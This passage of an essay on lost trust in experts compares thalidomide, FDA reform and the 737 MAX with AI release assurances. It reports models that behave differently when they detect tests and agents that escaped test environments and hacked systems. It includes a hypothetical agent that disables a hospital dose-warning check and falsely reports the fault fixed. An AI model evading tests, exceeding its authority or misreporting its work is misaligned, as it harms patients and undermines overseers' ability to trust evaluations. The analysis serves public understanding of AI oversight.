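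Professional bodies needed state governments to make their vaccine schedules official. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed one alliance to agree on shared recommendations, and ten north-eastern states and New York City formed another. *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (Kates and Bell, 2026) found that 22 states had rejected at least some federal advice on childhood vaccines by September 2025, most of them only on COVID-19. By 20 January 2026 the count was 28, including Washington, D.C., and 25 of those had abandoned federal advice on all childhood vaccines. Most chose to follow the AAP.

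The states divided by party. By January, every state with an established Democratic governor had broken away, along with only four states with Republican governors. Virginia followed in February, after a Democrat succeeded its Republican governor, and by March 30 states had broken away in total.

States and insurers then began to make the new arrangements more permanent. In September 2025 the main association of American health insurers promised that its members would keep covering, until the end of 2026, every vaccine that was recommended at the start of that month. CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters* reports that a dozen states passed laws to protect childhood vaccine recommendations. It also reports that state legislators had proposed 209 measures to weaken vaccination rules or trust in vaccines. Nine became law, and no state abolished its core requirements.

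Restoring the old federal schedule was not enough to bring back the states that had made these changes. KFF (2026) noted that Murphy's ruling did not alter the states' decisions, and that by keeping their own recommendations they could avoid switching with each new court order. Even a state official who agreed with the CDC again would have to consider whether that agreement would last.

The rivals cannot do everything ACIP did, because they do not control the federal programme that pays for children's vaccines and have far less money and staff. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the medical societies' advice "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one". They also have interests of their own. The AAP and the Infectious Diseases Society of America, which publishes *IDSA Reporter*, were among the organisations that sued the government over ACIP.

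One of the new bodies, the Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota, publishes its methods for finding and reviewing studies so that others can check its conclusions. Walensky, whose own claim about vaccinated people in 2021 went beyond the evidence, praised this openness at a medical conference in October 2026. At the same event, Demetre Daskalakis, a New York doctor, advised colleagues to check anything on the CDC's website against other sources. Few parents have the time or training to do that, so the split leaves most of them choosing which authority to defer to, often by following their party.

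Most Americans still trust the vaccines themselves. In the Harvard poll, 77 per cent, including majorities in both parties, said that children should have to be vaccinated to attend school. KFF (2026) found in October that confidence in many long-established childhood vaccines was high among supporters of both parties, although about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing out the doses was healthier. But measles is so contagious that a small unvaccinated minority can cause outbreaks. New York declared a measles emergency in October 2026. PBS News' *U.S. school vaccination rates inch down again as exemptions reach record high* (2026) reported that the share of pupils excused from vaccination had reached a record high for the fourth year in a row, mostly because of parents' non-medical objections. That rise began before Kennedy took office, so the dismissal of the committee cannot have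 started it.

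## What governments put in place of trusted experts

American states that stopped trusting the CDC's vaccine advice were able to turn to advice that pediatricians already published. Other governments have had to create a substitute or give more power to a weak existing body. The sedative thalidomide and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner killed or injured people after experts had called them safe, and after each failure governments changed whose judgment they relied on.

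### A sedative with almost no safety evidence

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in November 1957. Its main appeal was that an overdose apparently could not kill people, unlike an overdose of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time. *The History of Thalidomide* describes how weak the evidence for this was. Mice had survived more than 16 times the dose at which a common barbiturate killed half the mice given it. But thalidomide hardly dissolves in water, and the mice survived largely because they absorbed so little of it. Grünenthal had not measured how much reached their blood. The chief pharmacologist at Distillers, which sold the drug in Britain, raised the possibility of poor absorption in print. He later found that a finely ground version in sugar solution, like one Grünenthal sold for children, was highly toxic to mice. Neither company tested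 thalidomide on pregnant animals while it was on sale.

Neither Britain nor West Germany required companies to convince a regulator that a new drug was safe. A British committee considered thalidomide in 1958, but only to settle the price rules for prescriptions. According to The National Archives' *Thalidomide and society*, the committee did no testing, saw the manufacturer's marketing literature, and classified thalidomide as a "new drug of proved value". The New York Review of Books recounts that Distillers advertised the drug to doctors in The Lancet as "outstandingly safe".

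In October 1959 a German neurologist told Grünenthal, the maker of thalidomide, that three patients who had taken the drug for a year had nerve damage. The company replied that it had heard of no such side effects, although pharmacists and doctors had been reporting them since April. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage.

German doctors were also seeing far more babies with shortened or missing limbs. One pediatrician, Weicker, found in August 1961 that five of 20 mothers had taken thalidomide, but he stopped suspecting the drug because he had heard, wrongly, that Americans used it widely and had no such births. Another, Widukind Lenz, wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November that he suspected the drug. An Australian obstetrician, William McBride, had reached the same conclusion independently. By early December the companies had withdrawn thalidomide in Germany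 and Britain.

Nobody knows how many children thalidomide harmed. The New York Review of Books gives a figure of up to 12,000, *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* more than 10,000, and The National Archives more than 24,000. None of these figures includes miscarriages. Many mothers could not remember what they had taken, or had taken the drug in a mixture whose label did not name it, and doctors had lost or destroyed records.

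### Why the United States held back

In September 1960, the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the previous month, because a sleeping pill seemed easy to review. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but the drug could go on sale if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days.

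In *Autobiographical Reflections*, Kelsey recalled that many of the doctors' reports in the application were "more testimonials than scientific studies". A chemist and another pharmacologist also found gaps. The FDA told Merrell that the application was incomplete, and repeated this each time the company resubmitted it. In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide. Merrell's representative had known about the letter but had not mentioned it in several telephone calls. Kelsey began to ask about pregnancy, because if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, nine months might harm a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug's use only late in pregnancy. The company offered to print a warning on the label, and complained that it was missing the Christmas season, when sedatives sold best.

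The news from Germany about missing limbs surprised Kelsey. She had said only that Merrell had not shown thalidomide to be safe, not that it was dangerous. The usual four outcomes of a yes-or-no judgment leave out this answer. To give it, an expert needs to know only what good evidence would look like, which is much easier than predicting an unprecedented harm.

Sceptics think the country was also lucky. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian research group, points out that the FDA was still reviewing the drug when the news broke and might still have approved it. That is plausible, since Merrell had already accepted a warning about pregnancy. Such a warning would not have protected women who did not yet know they were pregnant, and thalidomide does its worst damage at about five to seven weeks. But the delay helped, because it gave doctors elsewhere time to discover the harm.

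The FDA also missed how widely Merrell was distributing thalidomide. While the application was pending, the company had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Merrell called this a clinical trial, but its salesmen told many of the doctors not to bother much with records. The FDA believed only the 30 or 40 investigators named in the application had the drug, and it did not ask for the full list of doctors until April 1962. It eventually traced 17 affected children in the United States. The mothers of about ten had received tablets from Merrell's trial, and the other mothers had taken thalidomide obtained abroad.

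### How the FDA gained power

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying since 1959 to stop companies from selling dubious new drugs at high prices. By the summer of 1962 his bill was in trouble. His staff then gave Kelsey's story to a reporter at The Washington Post, which introduced her in July as a heroine. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and in October Congress passed the bill, known as the Kefauver-Harris amendments. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whose history of the FDA is reviewed in Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, calls the article "a carefully timed leak". The law depended not only on the disaster but also on Kefauver having a draft ready and an official whom the public admired.

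The 1962 amendments required manufacturers to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, whereas previously they could sell it if the FDA did not object. Manufacturers also had to prove with "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe, and had to submit a plan before testing it on people. Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages of evidence when it applied to sell a drug in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

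Carpenter (2007) argues in *Reputation and Power* that the FDA's reputation and its legal powers strengthened each other. Companies that feared and respected the FDA did what it wanted without being ordered to, and its successes then justified giving it more power. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he described Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide as the "most vivid event" in building that reputation. Courts deferred to the FDA in the following decades, and many countries copied its rules. The thalidomide disaster therefore discredited the drug companies' assurances and made people more willing to believe a government agency.

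The FDA later lost some of that credibility. In 2004 the painkiller Vioxx came off the market. The agency had been slow to act on evidence that the drug caused heart attacks. The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2006.

### Britain's voluntary committee

Britain had no comparable agency to strengthen. Richard Crossman, then the opposition's health spokesman, complained in 1963 that "any drug manufacturer would market any drug product, however inadequately tested" (quoted by Social Audit). But the government's medical advisers had trusted the industry. In November 1962 they reported that companies tested new drugs effectively, within the limits of the science of the time, and "firmly rejected" having a central authority do the testing (Hansard, 1962). They wanted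 experts to review the companies' evidence instead.

The result, in 1963, was the Committee on Safety of Drugs, chaired by the Edinburgh physician Sir Derrick Dunlop. Its decisions had no legal force. Two of the advisers dissented and asked for a law, but ministers replied that legislation would take too long and that a voluntary scheme would work (Hansard, 1963). The scheme mostly worked. Wilson's *Living with Drugs* describes how the committee settled matters with companies by telephone, and how a manufacturer without enough evidence would usually withdraw its drug before the committee could refuse it. Companies cooperated because they expected something stricter otherwise. By July 1965 the committee knew of five drugs that had gone on sale without its approval, apparently through misunderstandings. It later cleared three, and the makers stopped selling the other two.

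Parliament replaced the voluntary scheme anyway. The Medicines Act of 1968 required companies to get a certificate before testing a drug on patients and a licence before selling it, and to show that the drug worked, as *Orphans in the Market* explains. Licensing began in 1971 and at first covered only new drugs. Officials did not finish reviewing the thousands of older ones until 1990, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. A writer in The Spectator (1970) called the voluntary committee "a roaring success" and blamed the change on a Labour minister who had opposed the committee from the start. Hartley and Maynard (1982), who studied the costs of the Act, discussed going back to a voluntary scheme.

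The Dunlop committee is evidence that a regulator can win cooperation without legal powers, but only under favourable conditions. The drug industry had just suffered a scandal, and ministers were openly reviewing the law. A voluntary body set up when companies feared neither the public nor Parliament would have had less leverage.

West Germany, where the drug had harmed the most children, took even longer. It passed a law requiring proof of safety and efficacy in 1976, and the law took effect in 1978. The scale of a disaster therefore does not reliably predict how quickly a government will act.

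### The cost of fewer new drugs

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) argued that the American amendments had done patients more harm than good. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as medicines from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To find out how much of this fall was due to the law, Peltzman estimated how many new drugs there would have been without it. He assumed that companies want a certain total number of drugs on the market, N*, which rises with the number of prescriptions and with spending on doctors. If N is the number already introduced, then the number of new drugs in a year is

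n = k(N* − N),

where k is the share of the gap that companies close each year. Data from 1948 to 1962 put k at about two thirds. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, some 25 more than companies actually introduced, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

Peltzman had only 15 years of data, and anything else that changed in 1962 would look like an effect of the law. Thalidomide is the obvious candidate, since it might have frightened companies into caution even without the law. His comparison with Britain partly addresses this problem. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Thalidomide had frightened the British at least as much, so the fall in the ratio suggests that the stricter American law had a large effect of its own.

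The drop in new drugs was a loss to patients only if the missing drugs would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a drug that did not work. Sales of new drugs had held up well before 1962, so he concluded that few had been worthless. After weighing the money saved on ineffective drugs against the benefits lost, he estimated that the amendments cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all their medicines. The weak point in his argument is that it relies on doctors to learn from experience which drugs are bad, and thalidomide had sold extremely well.

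Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, recounts the FDA's reply in Senate hearings in 1973. Officials said the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, which was true, but Peltzman's equation accounted for that. They said the number of important new drugs had stayed steady, which was the better objection, although it depended on who decided what was important. They also denied that Americans lacked any valuable drug "known to be safe and effective", which Seidman found nearly circular because the FDA itself decided what was known. Finally, they said the benefits of regulation far outweighed its costs, but they had not measured either.

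The pharmacologist William Wardell made a case that the FDA found harder to dismiss. He compared particular drugs and found that many reached British patients first, a delay that critics called the "drug lag". The FDA had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. In 1974 the head of its drug bureau conceded that some medicines available abroad would be improvements and that strict standards inevitably caused some delay, but he still opposed repealing the amendments. Practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, supported his caution. Peltzman had cited it as something Americans were missing, but doctors found that it could badly damage the eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

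Seidman also explained why regulators tend to delay. Patients injured by an approved drug can appear before Congress, but those who would have benefited from a drug that was held back rarely know it. The FDA's commissioner said he could not find any congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug. An agency that loses credibility for missing dangers but not for raising false alarms will raise more false alarms, even if they cause more deaths.

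Pressure from patients eventually changed this. People with AIDS and cancer campaigned in the 1980s for faster access to experimental drugs, and from 1992 companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. *20 Years of FDA Leadership in Novel Cancer Drug Approvals* (2025), by the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, found that the FDA had approved 143 of 152 new cancer drugs before its European counterpart, counting only drugs that both had approved since 2003. The drug lag has therefore gone, at least for cancer, but Peltzman's larger complaint was about drugs that companies never developed, which don't appear in a comparison of approval dates.

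### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators had long relied on one another. The regulator in the country that builds an aircraft certifies its design, and other regulators usually accept most of its findings after a limited review of their own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's designs.

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. FAA analysts estimated that, without a correction, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

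China and Indonesia grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019. The same day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assured other regulators that it was safe to fly. Regulators in Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union normally waited for the FAA, but they grounded the plane on 12 March, before investigators had established the cause of the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Canada followed on the morning of 13 March, and the United States was almost the last to act, grounding the plane that afternoon.

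Foreign regulators soon had better reasons to doubt the FAA. Since 2009, it had authorised a unit of Boeing employees to check on its behalf that designs met its rules. Such delegation is decades old and has a sensible basis, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could never employ enough of its own. But Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and important FAA staff did not know. In October 2019, a panel with members from ten aviation authorities found that the FAA had understood too little about MCAS to assess it independently, so foreign regulators who deferred to the FAA on MCAS had unknowingly been deferring to Boeing. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

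Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law required manufacturers to disclose systems such as MCAS to the FAA and gave the agency the power to approve the individual employees who acted on its behalf. It also introduced penalties for managers who put pressure on those employees. The law still allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers, because ending that practice would have required a far larger agency.

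The FAA cleared the corrected Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020. Canada and EASA waited until January 2021, after conducting their own test flights and reviews. Both let pilots silence a distracting false alarm using a method the FAA had not adopted. EASA's director said the agency would examine American designs more closely. China approved the aircraft in December 2021, but its airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

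By 2026 the authorities again accepted each other's work in most routine cases. Their agreements had remained in force throughout, but EASA still made its own assessments of new or critical systems in Boeing aircraft. The FAA's trust in Boeing also recovered slowly, with a setback in January 2024 when a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for new aircraft, a job the FAA had taken over in 2019. Separate assessments had also become a trade issue. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to withdraw certification from Canadian-built aircraft because Canada had not approved several American business jets.

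### What determines the response

In these cases and those of beef, reactors and vaccines, governments responded to lost trust in four ways: they strengthened the gatekeeper, reversed the burden of proof, had other bodies duplicate assessments, or replaced expert discretion with fixed rules. Governments often combine these responses, as the 1962 amendments did with the first two.

Legislators are most willing to strengthen a regulator that earned credit for how it handled the failure, as the FDA did. If the regulator shares the blame, they may take the job away, as Britain did when it gave food safety to the new Food Standards Agency. But Congress gave the FAA more power even though the FAA had failed, because no other American body could certify an airliner. An expert agency can keep its authority after losing much of its credibility if no other body can do its job.

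Reversing the burden of proof works best when the manufacturer can produce the missing evidence and the public can wait for it without much harm. Thalidomide met both conditions, since patients had other sedatives. AIDS drugs met them less well, so the patients with the most to fear from an unsafe drug campaigned for weaker rules. Proposals to license AI systems before release raise the same question of what people lose by waiting.

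Duplicate assessments need a second body that already has the skill and legal authority to disagree with the first. EASA and Canada's regulator had engineers and test pilots. A small country with neither could ground the 737 MAX, but had to rely on others to judge when it was safe to fly again. Goldman's condition for counting experts also applies here, because a second regulator that only rereads the manufacturer's documents will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. EASA's own test flights were therefore better evidence about the plane's safety than its formal approval.

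Fixed rules appeal to legislators who no longer trust anyone's discretion, provided that they can describe the danger simply. Germany's nuclear phase-out, for example, set closing dates that no safety assessment could change. Similarly, the American aviation law of 2020 barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner after 27 December 2022 unless the cockpit had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two new versions of the 737 MAX lacked one and missed the deadline. Boeing argued that pilots who flew several versions of the 737 would be safer if the cockpits stayed alike, and in December 2022 Congress exempted both versions in return for other safety changes. Legislators had meant the rule to settle technical questions like this one in advance.

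## How a mistaken assurance about an AI system could destroy trust

The FAA had decades of credibility when the Boeing 737 MAX crashed, but scientists who work on AI start from a weaker position. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared American adults' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using 13 questions about qualities such as competence and bias. AI scientists got the worst ratings overall in both 2024 and 2025. The table gives some of the average scores, from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable.

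| | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating mainly to doubts about prudence, particularly the belief that AI research has unintended consequences. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found the same worry in October 2025, when 69.5 per cent of 2,519 adults agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. But AI scientists trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52), and by much less on competence (0.26), so people seem to doubt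 their care and motives more than their skill.

In 2025 liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. When Republicans lost confidence in scientists after COVID-19, most Democrats kept theirs. AI scientists have no similarly loyal party, so a serious failure could reduce trust in them on both sides at once. It could also start a partisan dispute if politicians disagreed about whom to blame.

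Company leaders have even less trust to lose. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45 per cent of American adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 per cent had not much, 21 per cent had some and 3 per cent had a lot. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Nearly three quarters were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing it on their own (33 per cent).

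Other polls had similar results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64 per cent held that view and only 8 per cent thought development was too slow. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent a year earlier. According to Stanford HAI (2026), however, people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

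### Whether people trust independent evaluators

Neither Walter and colleagues nor Quinnipiac measured trust in independent safety evaluators, such as METR or Britain's AI Security Institute. Someone who hears "AI scientist" may think of a person who builds the systems, and people can want independent standards without trusting those who check whether systems meet them.

Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup poll in which 72 per cent said independent experts should test AI systems before release, compared with 48 per cent for the government and 37 per cent for each company. The poll shows whom people want to do the testing, but they may never have heard of anyone who does it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked whether people trusted the American government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular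 model was safe. The government got 30 per cent and Anthropic 14 per cent, while 56 per cent said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Verasight did not offer independent evaluators as an answer.

For *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked 2,000 adults whose guidance on AI safety they would trust most. Sixty-nine per cent chose sources that included international bodies and AI researchers at universities and nonprofits. But the full results, in the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that one in five trusted nobody, including 26 per cent of those who knew most about what AI can do. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, and the most common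 answer was "none of the above". They interpreted this as having no opinion, though people who distrusted every institution on the list would have given the same answer.

Independent evaluators therefore seem to have the public's goodwill but not yet much of a reputation. This makes them vulnerable to bad news, which Poortinga and Pidgeon found influences undecided people more than good news does. By contrast, few people trust the leaders of AI companies, but governments, hospitals and businesses still act on the companies' assessments because nobody else knows the systems as well. A mistaken assurance would do the most damage if it ended that reliance.

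### How a company decides that a model is safe to release

Before releasing a powerful model, a company usually sets a capability threshold, tests the model against it, adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and publishes its reasoning in a document called a system card. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to false reassurance.

A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection, such as being able to give substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. The large companies write their own thresholds, but only for dangers that someone has thought of. Similarly, Grünenthal tested whether an overdose of thalidomide would kill mice but never tested the drug on pregnant mice.

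Testers then give the model questions and tasks to find out whether it has the ability. Success proves that it does, but failure is harder to interpret because the testers may have phrased the task badly, allowed too little time, or lacked tools that a customer will later connect to the model.

Testers also see far fewer cases than users will. If a model behaves dangerously at a rate p, the chance of seeing no dangerous behaviour in n independent runs is

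(1 − p)ⁿ,

which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. A model that does a million tasks a day could still behave dangerously 1,000 times a day.

Even this assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model behaved worse in some of the tests. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions on 1 per cent of real tasks but never when it detects a test, and that it detects nine tests in ten. It would then misbehave in only 0.1 per cent of tests. Testers who ran 300 tests would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with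 5 per cent if the model could not detect tests.

If the model may have crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate software that blocks suspicious exchanges, and close the accounts of customers who keep trying. The company may then call a model with dangerous abilities safe, much as ministers called beef safe because slaughterhouses were supposed to remove the infected parts. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they had examined, although doing so was taking much longer than before. Adding more safeguards helps less than it appears to if the same weakness defeats them all.

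Someone must turn the evidence into a conclusion such as "low risk". That person usually works for the developer, which wants to sell the model. An outside evaluator is more independent but generally relies on the developer for access and may have little time before the launch. Even if both are honest, these pressures affect how they settle doubtful points, such as whether one alarming result was a fluke. They can also decline to give a reassuring answer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons. Frances Kelsey similarly declined to accept that thalidomide was safe, though she kept the drug off the US market.

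The company also writes the system card. Cards can run to more than a hundred pages, and most people who hear about one learn only its main conclusion, just as most readers of Rasmussen's reactor study saw only the summary. An outsider can check the tests a card describes for errors but can't tell whether the company left out other tests.

### Warnings and assurances in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of test results. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October to do more complex work with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than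 Predecessor'*, reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised and whether it reported its own actions accurately.

OpenAI deserves some credit for giving up a planned launch, like the managers in White and Eiser's stories who openly shut down a plant. The decision also shows that the company's tests can catch a serious fault, but not how many they miss. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, customers had to rely largely on the company to know whether the new model behaved better.

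Other failures happened before any release. In a December 2026 story about planned European investigations, Reuters recounted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that year that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* that two OpenAI test models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A release decision could not have prevented these break-ins, because they happened during testing. The developers had in effect wrongly judged their test environments to be secure enough.

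The companies probably lost less trust by disclosing these misses than they would have by hiding them. But disclosure is weaker evidence of openness when the victim would probably have noticed the break-in and complained.

Some of the people who knew the process best no longer trusted the companies. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September with a warning about human extinction.

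Robinson's criticism deserves to be taken seriously because he had seen how OpenAI wrote its reports, and because it concerned the company's conduct, which laypeople can judge more easily than a technical result. But a company with a broken culture can still write a correct report, and one person's account of an employer may be unfair. His criticism would have been more informative to outsiders if he had identified a particular finding that OpenAI overstated or left out.

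On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people took his advice, independent organisations might gain skilled evaluators, and the companies could no longer point to their safety staff as proof of good intentions. But the assessors who stayed would probably be less inclined to object, so their agreement that a model was safe would be weaker evidence that it was. There would also be fewer people inside the companies to tell outsiders when an assessment was wrong.

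### An assurance that outsiders cannot check

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found these while testing unreleased models and had told the American government first. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies planned to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

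The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They had good reason, since the details could help attackers, but the secrecy left most cryptographers unable to check either the warning or the reassurance. Britain's cyber security agency provided a partial check. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that the agency considered the discovery new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat.

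The British agency's confirmation is better evidence than the companies' word alone, since the agency does not sell AI models. But the American government had briefed the agency after hearing from the companies, so the British view of how soon an attack might come may depend on the same information as the companies' view. If so, it adds little by Goldman's test. That two companies found weaknesses separately makes the discovery more credible, but it also suggests that a third group could find them, perhaps one that would not announce it.

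The word "immediate" leaves room for misunderstanding, as it did when the Japanese government used it about radiation after Fukushima. On 2 December America's National Security Agency had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. That advice is consistent with the reassurance, because replacing cryptography takes so long that organisations must start well before an attack is possible. But if criminals exploited the weaknesses during the changeover, many people would remember only that two AI companies had told them not to worry.

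### A hypothetical failure in hospitals

Suppose a company releases an AI agent that maintains other firms' software. Its system card rates the risk of the agent exceeding its authority as "low", because testers saw no serious violation in 3,000 simulated jobs. Six months later, a firm that supplies prescribing software to hospitals tells the agent to clear a backlog of faults by Friday. The agent cannot repair a check that warns doctors about dangerous doses, so it switches the check off and reports the fault as fixed. Eleven patients die over the weekend before a pharmacist notices that the warnings are missing.

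The company might have run its tests competently and reported them honestly. As calculated earlier, 3,000 clean runs are compatible with one violation in every 1,000 jobs. If the agent did 50,000 jobs a day, it would commit 50 violations a day, most of them too harmless for anyone to notice. But the company might have been careless or dishonest. Blame should stay mostly with the company if its conduct caused the failure, and should spread to everyone who uses the same tests if those tests cannot detect this fault.

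Outside review helps an observer tell whether the company was at fault or the standard tests could not detect the problem. Suppose the observer thinks these explanations equally likely, then learns that an independent evaluator had examined the agent and passed it. If the tests could not detect the problem, the chance of the evaluator passing the agent might be 90 per cent. If the company was at fault, it might be only 30 per cent, since a competent outsider would often have caught the problem. Because the pass is three times as likely if the tests are to blame, the probability of that explanation rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

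Now suppose investigators find that the company's testers had once seen the agent switch off a safety check, and that managers left the result out of the system card. If this discovery is ten times as likely when the company is at fault as when the tests are, the odds that the tests are to blame fall from 3:1 to 3:10, or 23 per cent. The numbers are invented to illustrate how concealment can shift blame back to one company even after an outsider has approved its work.

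Others could still lose trust even if the company had concealed the problem. Rival companies have the same reasons to hide an awkward result, so a hospital manager might reasonably wonder whether they had done so too, unless they had let outsiders see all their tests. The independent evaluator would also have to explain why it missed the problem, as the FAA had to after Boeing deceived it about MCAS. It would have a better defence if it had said publicly before the deaths that the company had shown it only some of the results.

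Prior dissent could even raise some experts' standing. If a tester had warned in writing that the agent switched off safety checks when it faced a deadline, and managers had overruled the warning, the public would learn that safety experts had found the danger. The tester might become a trusted figure, as Kelsey did. A vague complaint about the company's priorities would be much weaker evidence, since after almost any disaster journalists can find someone who predicted trouble. A dated warning from an independent evaluator would be especially strong, because everyone could see that the fault was identified in advance.

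The public might not follow these distinctions closely. The Manila Times (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought genetically modified food was safe fell to 37 per cent by 2014 and 27 per cent by 2020, even though scientists broadly agreed that it was. Many people may conclude only that AI experts called the agent safe and patients died. Officials and large buyers have more reason to investigate who knew what, and their decisions would largely determine whether the loss of trust became a collapse.

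Evaluators as a group would be hurt most if investigators found no misconduct. Suppose the company had published every result, nobody had objected, and both an independent evaluator and a government institute had run similar tests and agreed with the finding. All three might keep their reputations for honesty, but the failure would cast doubt on every assessment that relied on the same tests. A hospital using a rival company's agent would have good reason to switch it off until someone devised a test that could detect the fault, even if the rival had never made a mistake.

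## What happens when warnings about AI do not come true

Failed warnings reduce trust in experts more slowly than failed assurances, which people usually notice when someone is hurt. People hear of a danger, see nothing happen and eventually stop listening. Some critics think AI safety experts have already lost much of their credibility this way.

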